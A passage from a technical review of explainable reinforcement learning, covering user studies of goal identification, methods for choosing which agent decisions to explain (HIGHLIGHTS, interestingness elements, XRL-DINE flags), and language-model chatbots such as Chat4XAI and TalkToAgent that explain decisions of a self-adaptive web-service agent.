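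These methods suit tasks that end in success or failure. SWIM runs indefinitely, and its action-values can be negative, which makes the conversion formula meaningless. A team would have to define success over a period, such as loading pages in under one second for the next ten minutes, and train a predictor for it. The team would also need a separate probability for each goal, because an action that improves the chance of fast pages may reduce the chance of staying within budget.

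The agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward, which may not be the one most likely to succeed. For example, it might accept a slightly higher risk of slow pages to save a lot of money. A tool can still report the probability of success as a forecast, but it should not say the agent chose the action because of that probability.

### Whether people can identify an agent's goal

Few studies have tested whether explanations reveal what an agent is trying to achieve. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, did so with the video game Ms. Pacman, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Eating an energy pill lets the player eat ghosts for a short time. The researchers trained four agents with different rewards:

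- Eat dots: 1 point for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: 1 point for each.
- Survive: 0.5 points for every time step alive.
- Lose a life: minus 0.5 points for every time step alive.

One hundred people recruited online each saw four types of explanation. The first was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The second used text and a chart to describe the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, based on the method from the drone example. The third was a sentence naming the agent's next action, and the fourth was a saliency map, an image highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced that action. For each type, participants answered four questions by choosing one of the four goals and rating their confidence. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

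| Explanation | Correct | Confident or very confident answers (of 400) | Correct among those | Rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 180 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 220 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the video beat guessing for every goal. With it, participants recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts most often (69.3%) and the one that ate dots least often (40.5%). They mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they recognised it. The two agents' routes overlap, since an agent looking for pills eats dots on the way.

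Explanations of the next action did worst because one action can serve many goals. Ms. Pacman may turn left to reach a dot, to chase a ghost or to escape from one. The four agents' rewards differ in what they add up to over time, and a single move shows little of that. Participants seem to have relied on their own assumptions instead. When they saw only the next action, they chose "survive" in 144 of 400 answers and "lose a life" in 86. This partly explains why they recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but the other three less than 25% of the time on average.

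Another problem with saliency maps is that they help only if the viewer and the network connect the same parts of the screen with the same goal. The most popular answer was wrong for all four agents.

The expected rewards mainly helped participants identify the agent that was trying to lose a life, which they did 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants could recognize it by the minus sign. To tell the other three apart, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of a given size and frequency, and they identified those agents correctly about 30% of the time on average.

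Participants were also overconfident. They were highly confident in more than half of their answers about the next action, but only 28% of those answers were right, and only 21% of the "very confident" ones. Their ratings of how well they understood each explanation were also a poor guide to accuracy. They rated the sentence naming the next action almost as high as the video, and rated the expected rewards lowest even though these came second in accuracy. This is a reason to be cautious about the high ratings for probabilities of success in Cruz and colleagues' survey.

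The comparison has weaknesses. The video differed from the other explanations in medium as well as content, so it may have succeeded simply because people could watch the agent act. A group that watched ordinary footage would have tested this. Towers and colleagues acknowledge that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, that four questions per type is few, and that the agents sometimes pursued their goals badly. Some explanations of single decisions may also still help people identify goals. In the Pacman study by Huber and colleagues, counterfactual states roughly doubled the number of goals people identified.

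### When the goals are named on screen

An engineer using XRL-DINE has an easier task because the dashboard names the three goals and shows how much each contributes to a decision. Engineers answered 77% of the questions about SWIM's goals correctly without seeing the reward function. They also dealt with one agent that balanced three known goals, while the Ms. Pacman participants had to tell apart four agents that each pursued a single goal. The low scores in the Ms. Pacman study therefore do not predict how well people will do with a labelled dashboard.

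Labels can still mislead, because a channel's formula may not match its name. If the formula for SWIM's "user satisfaction" channel doesn't penalize three-second waits, the dashboard will still show that channel with the heaviest weight. Operators would find the fault only by comparing the channel with actual response times.

Inferring a long-term aim from one decision also remains difficult. Costs helped determine the decision at step 13, but this does not mean that saving money is the agent's main aim. To identify the main aim, an engineer can count how often each goal determines the agent's decision across many logged states, and check what the system gained and gave up over the same period.

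A team could adapt the Ms. Pacman test to check whether its own dashboard is good enough. It would train several SWIM agents with different weights, hide the weights, and ask engineers to match each agent to a written description of an owner's priorities. One group would use the explanations and another only the ordinary monitoring display. The team could also include an agent with a deliberately faulty formula to see whether the labels lead people to overlook the fault.

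## Choosing which decisions to explain while the agent keeps learning

An agent that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, and nobody can read an explanation of each one. Beyer and colleagues warn that constant explanations can cause people to overlook the important ones. Operators can't ask about decisions they didn't notice, so a tool that explains decisions on request also needs a rule for picking which ones to show unprompted.

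### Decisions where a wrong action would be costly

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, pick states by the gap between the best and worst action:

importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a fixed number of scenes, five in the experiments. A new state replaces the least important one in the collection if it is more important. Each scene lasts 40 time steps, including ten after the important state, so viewers see what led to the decision and what followed. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection to avoid keeping five nearly identical scenes.

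Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three Pacman agents with different amounts of training. Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the opening scenes of a run, and 2.4 times higher than with random scenes. The opening scenes were misleading, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on. In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS only when participants compared the two most similar agents. People's confidence often didn't match their accuracy.

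A single terrible action can distort this measure, as it can XRL-DINE's relative bars. The decision in the earlier SWIM example has an importance of 1.9. If the value of removing a server fell by 8 points, the importance would rise to 9.9, although the choice between the top two actions would be just as close. Amir and Amir acknowledge this weakness. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a later version that subtracts the second-best value instead of the worst, which gives 0.3 in both cases.

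Both versions favour decisions in which one action is far better than another, so they suit an operator who wants to know how the agent behaves when a mistake would have serious consequences. An engineer checking the trade-off between goals may learn more from decisions in which the actions are almost equally good, but the second version ranks these last.

HIGHLIGHTS selects decisions but doesn't explain them. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) therefore combines it with action-values for each reward channel, much as XRL-DINE combines its flags with reward channels. HIGHLIGHTS is still often used for comparison. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which is about written summaries of a policy, uses it as the baseline in its user study.

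### Common, rare and difficult situations

In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio argue that a large gap in action-values is only one reason to show a moment. They analyse the agent's history for four kinds of interestingness element:

- Frequency: states the agent visits very often or very rarely. Common states show its usual behaviour, and rare ones may show where it lacks experience.
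- Certainty: states in which it nearly always takes the same action, or spreads its choices widely.
- Value: minima, from which every observed next state is at least as good, and maxima, from which none is better.
- Sequences: the likeliest path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows how the agent gets out of difficulty.

They tested these elements on three agents that played Frogger, a video game in which a frog must cross a road and then a river. The first played well. The second detected cars from too far away, so it crossed too cautiously and often ran out of moves. The third never jumped onto a log because its reward function was faulty, with a penalty for drowning of 10,000 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal.

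The researchers recruited 82 people and analysed answers from 77. Each person saw six of 11 types of summary, with clips of all three agents side by side, and judged how far each agent could get and how much help it needed. The table shows how much their comparison of the agents differed from the agents' actual performance, on a scale of 0 (a perfect match) to 1.

| Moments in the summary | Level the agents can reach | Help they need |
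|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Half minima, half maxima | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| One path from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| One of each of six types | 0.52 | 0.24 |

People who saw common moments could accurately judge how far the agents could get, but not how much help the agents needed. The reverse was true for people who saw rare moments, and those who saw a mixture judged both well. Adding more types didn't help, as people who saw one moment of each type were the least confident and often wrong. A daily summary for SWIM might therefore include two ordinary decisions and two from unusual traffic.

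The agent with the faulty reward function is the most relevant to debugging, but the summaries did not make its problem clear. People tended to think it needed practice everywhere, when its main difficulty was getting onto the logs. The study's scores exaggerate this failure, marking people's ratings of this agent as almost completely wrong for every type of summary. The agent's results never varied, because it always stayed on the first level and lost all three lives, so the distance measure is near its maximum for any set of human ratings that varies.

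### The "Reward Channel Extremum" flag

XRL-DINE adapts minima and maxima to agents with several goals. Sequeira and Gervasio find them in a table of observed transitions, but SWIM's measurements are continuous, so the same state seldom recurs. Feit and colleagues use a trained model to predict the next states instead:

1. For the current state s, predict the next state for each of the five actions.
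2. For each reward channel, calculate the state-value V(s), the highest action-value in that state. Do the same for the five predicted states.
3. If all five predicted states have a higher value than the current one, the channel is at a minimum. If all five have a lower value, it is at a maximum.
4. Raise a flag only if the difference exceeds a threshold, φ. For a minimum, the current value must be at least φ below the lowest predicted value. For a maximum, it must be at least φ above the highest.

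The tool runs the same check on the overall agent. The example below takes the best value in each channel from the earlier SWIM example and uses invented predictions and the default φ of 0.1.

| Channel | Value now | Lowest predicted value | Highest predicted value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.6 | Minimum |
| Revenue | 2.5 | 2.38 | 2.46 | No flag: the drop may be only 0.04 |
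| Costs | −2.7 | −2.9 | −2.4 | No flag: some values are higher, some lower |

An operator could read the satisfaction flag as "The agent expects the outlook for response times to improve whatever it does next," perhaps because a new server is about to finish booting. The decision at a minimum is not necessarily critical, since even the worst action leads to a better state. The flag is more useful for following how the agent judges its situation over time.

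The dashboard places these flags on the curve of rewards already received, but the flags are about expected future rewards, so a "maximum" can appear where the curve has no peak.

Another problem is that the channel values assume different actions, as happens when sub-agents each learn from their own best next action. In the example, the channel values add up to 5.8, but the best single action is worth only 5.0. Using the overall agent's preferred action in every channel would avoid this mismatch.

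### Setting the thresholds

Feit and colleagues recorded one run of 62,000 time steps and filtered it with different values of φ and of ρ, the threshold for the "Uncertain Action" flag. Raising either threshold reduced the number of flags. The share of decisions with an "Uncertain Action" flag ranged from almost none to all, depending on ρ.

They use the number of flags as an indicator of mental effort, but only as a surrogate. Two flags can take very different amounts of effort to understand. In the published SWIM episode, the revenue sub-agent favoured adding a server from step 2 to step 13, and the overall agent chose something else each time. Twelve flags about this one conflict are easier to understand than three unrelated ones, though a tool could group them and show only when the conflict begins and ends. The count also doesn't reflect what people miss, so a threshold that hides every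 flag would bring it to zero while leaving the operator with no help.

The user study doesn't show which settings work best, because Metzger and colleagues kept ρ at 0.3 and φ at 0.1 throughout. A team could start with settings that fit the time people have to read flagged decisions. If 1% of 62,000 decisions are flagged and each takes 30 seconds to read, reading them all takes about five hours.

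Another drawback of thresholds is that they can produce dozens of flags during an incident and none on a quiet day. HIGHLIGHTS selects a fixed number of scenes, so it suits an engineer's daily review. But an operator can't know at nine in the morning whether a decision will still be among the day's top five by evening, so live alerts need a threshold, perhaps with an hourly limit on their number.

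### Unusual behaviour as a trigger

A tool can also offer an explanation when it detects an anomaly, meaning behaviour or input that differs from the normal pattern. Beyer and colleagues describe a system by Ziesche and colleagues in which a neural network detects anomalies in a model car and matches each to a known cause. Another project proposes detecting anomalies in an autonomous passenger ferry and then searching for the cause. Both projects are at an early stage, and the review lists when to explain as an open problem in the field.

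Anomaly triggers fit the finding that about half of the StarCraft viewers' "why" and "why didn't" questions followed something unexpected. But an operator may expect an event that is statistically unusual. The detector can also miss a mistake that the agent makes regularly. If SWIM's agent drops optional content every time traffic rises, that behaviour is statistically normal, even if the owner never wanted it. Finding such mistakes also requires sampling ordinary decisions.

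### When an explanation is worth the delay

Explaining a decision before carrying it out can help the operator act effectively, but it has drawbacks, such as delay. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems*, treat explanation as one of the steps the system can plan. They use a probabilistic reasoning tool to determine when the benefit outweighs the drawbacks. Their example is a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which attackers flood a site with requests. Pages may stay slow while the system explains its decision.

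Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020), in *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, consider an operator who supervises the system and steps in when a decision looks questionable. They add the risk that the operator judges badly. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how these factors combine. Suppose that:

- the agent's decision is wrong with probability p, and a wrong decision costs 20 points
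- an operator who sees an explanation corrects 80% of wrong decisions
- the operator also overrules 5% of right decisions, at the same cost of 20 points
- waiting for the operator costs 3 points

The net benefit of asking is then

0.8 · 20 · p − 0.05 · 20 · (1 − p) − 3 = 17p − 4

Asking is worthwhile only if p is above 4/17, or about 24%. If waiting cost 1 point, the limit would fall to about 12%.

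Estimating p is the hard part, since action-values don't provide it. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest asking for guidance in states the agent has rarely visited, as well as in uncertain ones. An engineer could check how often past decisions of each kind turned out badly. The operator's error rates also need measuring, and they will differ between people.

An operator who has been doing something else may need time to understand the situation. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) studies when the system should send advance notice, given the operator's training and the chance that they ignore it. For SWIM, such a notice might say that traffic is rising and that the agent may soon need approval for another server. Feit and colleagues point out that this line of work focuses on delay, whereas XRL-DINE is meant to reduce mental effort. That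 work also isn't specific to reinforcement learning, where p would have to change as the agent learns.

### Actions the agent chose at random

Selection rules can easily pick random exploratory actions, which have the least to explain. With ε at 0.05 and five actions to choose from, an agent that decides once a minute takes about 72 random actions a day, and about 58 of them differ from its highest-valued action. The action-values don't explain why the agent took these actions, but they can make the choices look interesting. For example, the "Uncertain Action" flag applies only when the overall agent chooses something other than the action a sub-agent values most highly. A random action meets that condition in any given channel 80% of the time. If the tool doesn't check the exploration flag, it will then use its template to describe the random action as more important for some goal.

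The correct explanation is that the agent removed a server at random to learn what would happen, and that it expected this to be worse than doing nothing. The action-values can still show the expected loss of reward, which is 5.0 − 3.1 = 1.9 in the earlier example. An engineer can use that figure to decide whether some actions are too risky to try on a live system.

Sequeira and Gervasio took their clips only from test games after training, so that exploration mistakes wouldn't look like the agent's real limitations. A system that learns in operation has no separate test period. Its explanation tool can leave random actions out of summaries of the policy, but it should keep them in the incident history because they affect real users. It should also mark the steps that follow a random action, since the agent may be correcting the effects of that action.

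### Before the agent has settled

Early action-values may reflect the initial values the engineer chose rather than anything the agent has learned. Two of the three Frogger agents began with a value of 5,000 for every action in every state, which encourages an agent to try them all. An explanation at that stage could show a large expected reward for an action the agent has never taken. For SWIM, the model that predicts next states is also unreliable at first, so false "Reward Channel Extremum" flags are likely.

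Inaccurate values also affect which decisions a tool selects. In the first HIGHLIGHTS experiment, participants clearly preferred its summaries only for the best-trained agent. Amir and Amir suggest that the other agents' less accurate values may have led HIGHLIGHTS to pick less useful scenes, though those agents also had fewer skills to show.

The published SWIM explanations avoid the problem by starting at step 22,575, after the agent's behaviour had first settled. At one decision a minute, that would leave operators without explanations for more than two weeks. During that time, a tool can still show measurements, recent changes, which actions were random, and how often the agent has tried an action in similar conditions. That count is more informative to an operator than an untested prediction.

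An engineer can decide when to turn on explanations by checking whether the agent's predicted rewards and states match the actual ones. This is a better test than whether the agent's behaviour has settled, because an agent can settle on a poor policy while its values are still inaccurate. The engineer can test each channel separately. In SWIM, costs depend only on the number of servers and the penalty for changes, so cost predictions may become reliable well before satisfaction predictions.

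### When the environment or the policy changes

Explanations can become unreliable again when the environment changes, and they expire once the agent learns a new policy.

Metzger and colleagues suggest that when a channel's reward falls below an earlier minimum, the environment may have changed in a way the sub-agent hasn't yet learned. But SWIM's revenue also falls when the agent turns off optional content. A drop that the sub-agent predicted is probably a trade-off, while repeated drops it didn't predict suggest that conditions have changed.

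The selection rules need updating too. If they count visits from the first day, last year's traffic will still look normal, so the count should cover only a recent period. If engineers raise ε to help the agent relearn, the agent will also take more random actions just when operators are likely to have more questions.

Comparing the policy before and after an update can show what the agent has learned. HIGHLIGHTS isn't designed for this because it summarises each agent separately, and two summaries may show different situations. *I Don't Think So* instead selects states in which two agents disagree and shows the steps around them. Its method compares different agents, but an engineer could apply the same idea to two saved copies of one agent:

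1. Run both copies on the same logged states, without exploration, and keep those in which they choose different actions.
2. Rank these by how much better the new copy rates its own choice than the old one's. Tiny differences may only mean that a near-tie has tipped the other way.
3. Group similar cases and compare the action-values for each channel to see which goal accounts for the change.
4. Repeat the comparison on states recorded after the update, because the new policy may lead to situations the old one never reached.

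Suppose the old copy rated No Adaptation at 5.0 and Add Server at 4.7, while the new copy rates Add Server at 5.2 because its expected revenue has risen by 0.5. The operator could read: "In traffic like this, the agent used to do nothing. It now adds a server because it expects more revenue from doing so." An engineer would still need to find out why the expected revenue rose. The servers may have become faster, or the agent may now turn optional content back on sooner.

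Saulières describes a related method that summarises how an agent behaves in states that differ from those it met in training. These summaries could warn operators before the agent adjusts to new conditions, whereas comparing saved copies of the agent shows what changed after it has adjusted.

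## Giving answers through a dashboard or a chatbot

Most of the explanations so far consist of numbers, such as action-values for each channel or predicted next states, and a tool has to present them in a form people can use. XRL-DINE displays the data in a dashboard and leaves the interpretation to the user. Newer tools pass the data to a language model, which writes an answer. These chatbot answers are easier to read than a dashboard, which takes practice, but they may not match the data.

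### The five panels of the dashboard

Four of the dashboard's panels share a time axis, and the fifth shows a single time step. When a user hovers over one element, the dashboard highlights the same step in the other panels. The table lists the questions each panel can help answer.

| Panel | What it shows | Questions it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| State | One line for each of SWIM's twelve variables | What is happening? What could the agent see? |
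| Rewards | The reward received in each channel, with "Reward Channel Extremum" flags | Which goals have gained or lost? |
| Actions | The overall agent's action at each step | Why is the system in this state? |
| Uncertain Actions | The action each overruled sub-agent preferred, in its channel's colour | Which goals were in conflict? |
| Reward Channel Dominance | Stacked bars for all five actions at the selected step | Why this action and not that one? Which goal decided? |

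At step 13 of the SWIM episode, for example, an engineer would see No Adaptation in the third panel and two coloured boxes in the fourth, Add Server for revenue and Remove Server for costs. Selecting the step brings up the bars that compare the actions. Feit and colleagues keep the whole history on screen so that users don't have to remember earlier steps, but show the bars only on request to avoid overloading users.

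The state panel is the hardest to read. Its variables have different units, so the dashboard converts each value to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the variable's average. If SWIM had nine servers on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented values), a drop from ten servers to eight would appear as a drop from +2 to −2. The user can see the change but not the number of servers. The traffic line is also confusing because it shows the time between requests, so it falls when traffic rises. A version for operators should use real units and plot requests per second.

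None of the five panels shows whether an action was random, what would have changed the agent's choice, or what will happen next. Metzger and colleagues describe the flags and bars as information that helps a user work out the causes of a decision, not as explanations in themselves. A chatbot can do some of that work for the user.

### Chat4XAI

Chat4XAI, the chatbot in *An AI Chatbot for Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Service-oriented Systems*, comes from the same research group. It uses XRL-DINE's output, according to Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*. In outline, it works as follows:

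1. XRL-DINE analyses the agent's decisions.
2. The chatbot combines this output with a designed prompt, the written instructions for the language model.
3. The user asks a question in ordinary language.
4. The language model, which the prototype reaches through OpenAI's ChatGPT interface, writes an answer.

Developers of older dialogue systems had to work out the likely questions and answers in advance. A language model removes that step, so people can ask in their own words. *Chat4XAI Explains Deep Reinforcement Learning Decisions* (2023), an announcement from the group's institute, paluno, names both the developers and the users of a system as its audience.

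The information in the prompt limits what the chatbot can explain. For step 13, a good prompt would include the action-values for every action and channel, the exploration flag, and a note that the values are predictions. XRL-DINE's template sentence alone would not be enough, because it omits the role of costs.

The researchers evaluated the chatbot's fidelity and stability on an adaptive service. Fidelity usually means that an explanation matches what it explains, and stability means that the answer stays the same when someone repeats the question. A chatbot needs both, since one that blamed traffic for every decision would be stable but not faithful. Belouadah and colleagues list this work among earlier studies that typically tested one language model in one environment, so its results may not carry over to other models or systems.

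### TalkToAgent

While Chat4XAI explains output that XRL-DINE has already produced, TalkToAgent can choose a tool and run a new analysis. Kim and colleagues divide the work among five roles. A language model, by default OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 2025, plays each role with separate instructions:

- The coordinator reads the question, chooses an explanation tool and fills in its settings, such as the time period.
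- The explainer describes the tool's output in words.
- The coder writes program code when a tool needs it, either to split the reward into parts or to create an alternative policy.
- The evaluator checks whether the code does what the user asked.
- The debugger works out what caused an error and advises the coder how to fix it.

Many questions need only the first two roles. In the simulated four-tank system, two pumps supply the water, and the two upper tanks drain into the two lower ones. The agent sets the pump voltages to keep the lower tanks at target levels. One question was which variable mattered most to the agent at 4,020 seconds. The coordinator called DeepSHAP, which estimates how much each measurement raised or lowered the agent's output. The largest contribution to the first pump's voltage, +5.8, came from the gap between tank 2's level and its target. The explainer wrote that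 the agent was mainly using that pump to correct tank 2's level.

The tool's output can itself be wrong. Kim and colleagues note that these figures differ slightly from others in their paper because they had corrected an error in the DeepSHAP code. A language model could describe the faulty figures as fluently as the corrected ones.

The test of the coordinator used 90 generated questions: 20 about which variables mattered, 20 about the agent's expected outcomes, and 50 "what if" questions. The test was run ten times, with and without a few sorted examples in the prompt.

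| Model | Sorted correctly with examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 88.7% | 85.0% |

When given examples, GPT-4.1 chose the wrong tool for about two of the 90 questions in each run. Most of these mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. The model filled in the settings correctly every time.

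Every test question belonged to one of the tool types, so the scores don't measure how the coordinator handles questions that no tool can answer. They also don't measure whether the final explanations were right.

### Three kinds of "what if"

Earlier tools mostly let people replace a single action. TalkToAgent lets them replace actions over a longer period, in three ways. The last column gives similar questions that someone might ask about SWIM.

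| What changes | Example from the tanks | Similar question for SWIM |
|---|---|---|
| The action | What if pump 1 stayed at a voltage of 2.5? | What if we kept ten servers running? |
| The manner of acting | Why not act more conservatively? | Why not change the number of servers more gradually? |
| The policy | Why not use an on-off controller? | Why not add a server whenever utilisation passes 80%? |

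In each case, the tool simulates the alternative for the chosen period, returns control to the agent, and compares the results with what the agent really did.

Questions about the manner of acting are the hardest to turn into numbers, because the agent has no setting for caution. TalkToAgent therefore reshapes the agent's sequence of actions with a smoothing factor, α:

new(t) = new(t − 1) + α · (old(t) − new(t − 1))

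Here old(t) is the agent's own action at step t and new(t) is the altered one. An α between 0 and 1 makes the actions change more gradually, which the tool treats as conservative. An α above 1 exaggerates the changes, which it treats as aggressive. Suppose the agent sets a pump to 5, 7 and 7, and the altered sequence also starts at 5. With α at 0.5, the second altered value is 5 + 0.5 · (7 − 5) = 6, and the third is 6 + 0.5 · (7 − 6) = 6.5.

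| Step | Agent's own action | Conservative (α = 0.5) | Aggressive (α = 1.5) | Opposite (α = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 6.25 | 5.75 | 4 |

The last column uses a different formula, which mirrors the actions around the starting value:

new(t) = old(0) + α · (old(t) − old(0))

While the agent's own action stays constant, each step of the first formula multiplies the distance between the two sequences by 1 − α. The distance halves when α is 0.5 and also when α is 1.5, but in the second case it changes sign, so the altered action overshoots (8), then undershoots (6.5). The formula would not work for opposite behaviour, where α is −1, because the distance would double at every step. The distance also grows when α is above 2, so a tool should limit how aggressive a request can be.

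SWIM's agent chooses from five separate actions, and actions such as "add a server" and "lower the dimmer" can't be averaged. An engineer could instead smooth the number of servers and round the result. But an operator who asks for a more conservative agent may want spare servers for a sudden rise in traffic, not slower changes. The chatbot should state how it interpreted the request and let the user correct it.

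### When the language model writes the policy

For the third kind of question, the coder writes a new policy as a program. Kim and colleagues tested ten such requests seven times each, allowing up to ten attempts per request. The debugger considerably reduced the number of attempts and failures. Without it, the coder often repeated the same kind of error, such as combining lists of different lengths.

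Some programs ran without an error message but did the wrong thing. One request was to run pump 1 at full power whenever the water in tank 1 fell below a certain level, but the program did so inconsistently. The evaluator caught this mistake, but in the published procedure it checks a program only after the debugger has intervened, so a program that runs on the first attempt is never checked. Anyone building a similar tool should check every program and run it only in an isolated simulator.

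When the coder splits a reward function into parts, ordinary software can check on every logged step that the parts add up to the original reward.

The measure used to compare behaviours also affects the answers. In all three "what if" answers that Kim and colleagues publish in full, the agent's own behaviour is rated better, partly because it earned more reward. The agent was trained to maximize that reward, so it has an advantage in any comparison that uses it. A site owner who disputes the trade-off in SWIM's reward function should compare response times, optional content and costs instead.

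### Fluent answers that the data doesn't support

One of those three answers also shows how an explanation can differ from the data behind it. Around 4,000 seconds, the water in tank 1 briefly moved the wrong way before heading for its target. The user asked whether the opposite action would prevent this. Kim and colleagues report that in the simulation, doing the opposite immediately eased the problem in tank 1 but made the same problem worse in tank 2 and worsened control overall. The chatbot answered that opposite control "worsens both instant and long-term control". This was reasonable overall, but it left out the benefit the user had asked about.

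An answer can also add a cause that isn't in the data. TalkToAgent's instructions tell the explainer to relate the results to how the system works, which makes answers more useful but also makes guesses more likely. For SWIM, a chatbot might give the plausible explanation that the agent waited because it expected traffic to fall, but the action-values contain no traffic forecast.

Belouadah and colleagues measured how often language models get such explanations wrong. They trained agents on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. For 15 states in each, they gave language models the state, the action, a description of the task and a score for each measurement's influence on the decision. People then rated the explanations from 0 to 2 on two measures:

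- Soundness: is the explanation right about what the action does and how it serves the agent's goal?
- Fidelity: does it name the measurements that most influenced the decision?

The same scheme could work for SWIM, with reward channels in place of measurements. In the earlier worked example, satisfaction and costs together led the agent to do nothing. An explanation that mentions both would score 2 for fidelity, and one that mentions only satisfaction would score 1. An explanation that doing nothing speeds up pages by freeing servers would score 0 for soundness, which in this scheme means it would also score 0 for fidelity.

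The table shows average soundness for the spacecraft. Fidelity scores were almost the same. In the second column, the language model criticised and rewrote its explanation over four rounds. In the third, the researchers had trained it further on 500 checked examples for each task.

| Model | Single answer | Criticised and rewritten | Trained on examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
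| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The top two models, which reason at length before answering, made almost no mistakes. The others did worse on the spacecraft than on the simpler pole task, where GPT-4o scored 1.78. An adaptive system with delays and several goals could be harder still. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and today's are far more capable, so the low scores are weak evidence about current models. The small model's improvement from 0.48 to 1.90 may still interest companies that can't send operating data to an outside provider, though they would need new examples whenever the system changed substantially.

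How much rewriting helped depended heavily on how well the language model could judge its own drafts. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 1.22 to 1.90 when DeepSeek R1 scored its drafts, but only to 1.27 when R1 just wrote the criticism. A team that can afford only one strong model should therefore use it to score the drafts.

Judging answers automatically has limits too. The majority vote of three language models matched the human raters' soundness score 76% of the time and their fidelity score 72% of the time. But 70% to 75% of the human scores were 2, so a judge that always gave a 2 would have matched them about as often. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.63 for soundness and 0.61 for fidelity, where 1 is perfect agreement.

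High fidelity means that an explanation matches the influence scores. Those scores are estimates, so a high-fidelity explanation may still not give the real reasons for the agent's decision.

### Explaining from memory

A language model may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the data it is given. *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?* (Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 explain 91 failures by agents in two well-known test environments, the spacecraft task and a grid of ice with holes in it. The researchers also used a disguised version of the spacecraft task that left out its name and reversed the order of the state data.

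Disguising the task made explanations more concise. GPT-5's and Llama 3.2's were correct less often, while DeepSeek-R1's were correct more often. Suntharamoorthy and colleagues see this as a sign that GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 relied partly on memory, but the disguise may instead have removed information they needed to interpret the numbers. GPT-5 scored all the explanations, including its own, which may have favoured it, though one of the researchers also reviewed them and found the scores mostly reliable.

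The same risk exists for SWIM. A language model was probably trained on many descriptions of web services that add servers when traffic rises, so it may give that standard reason even when an agent acted for a different one. Longer prompts do not easily fix this. In the 2026 study, adding the environment's full documentation lowered the average scores, mainly because the answers became wordier and followed the instructions less closely. A short description of the system with the relevant numbers may work better than the full documentation.

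Leaving the numbers out would be worse. Belouadah and colleagues cite research by Lu and colleagues (2025) in which language models struggled to work out an agent's behaviour from only a record of its actions.

### Checking an answer before relying on it

The simplest safeguard is to show the numbers next to the answer, with a link to the same step on the dashboard. Ordinary software can do part of the checking by confirming that every figure in the answer appears in the data, and that the goals named as reasons are the ones that outweighed the alternative. Better still, the software can calculate the smallest sufficient set of reasons first and leave only the wording to the language model.

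Changing the data is a good test of whether the language model uses it. In the worked example, an engineer could swap the satisfaction and revenue values for every action. The sums would stay the same, so the agent would still do nothing, but the reasons would now be revenue and costs. If the chatbot still gives satisfaction as a reason, its answer isn't based on the table.

Rephrasing a question can expose unstable answers. "Why didn't you add a server?" and "What was wrong with adding a server?" should lead to the same tool, time step and reasons, even if the wording differs. Kim and colleagues note that a language model's answers can vary between runs with identical settings, while the tools' results stay the same. If two answers disagree, the chatbot should show the tool's output without interpreting it. Agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than disagreement is of error, because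 a language model can repeat the same mistake.

Finally, a chatbot has to refuse questions that its tools can't answer. TalkToAgent's coordinator returns an error for requests its tools can't handle, and its coder rejects controllers more complex than simple rules. A team should test refusals with both answerable and unanswerable questions, and count invented answers and needless refusals. For SWIM, the unanswerable ones might include "Was it right to give up optional content?" and, if the log doesn't contain the agent's state, "Did the agent know about tonight's campaign?" A useful refusal offers the closest information available: "I can't judge whether that was right, but I can show the gains and losses the agent estimated."

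## Testing whether the answers are right and understood

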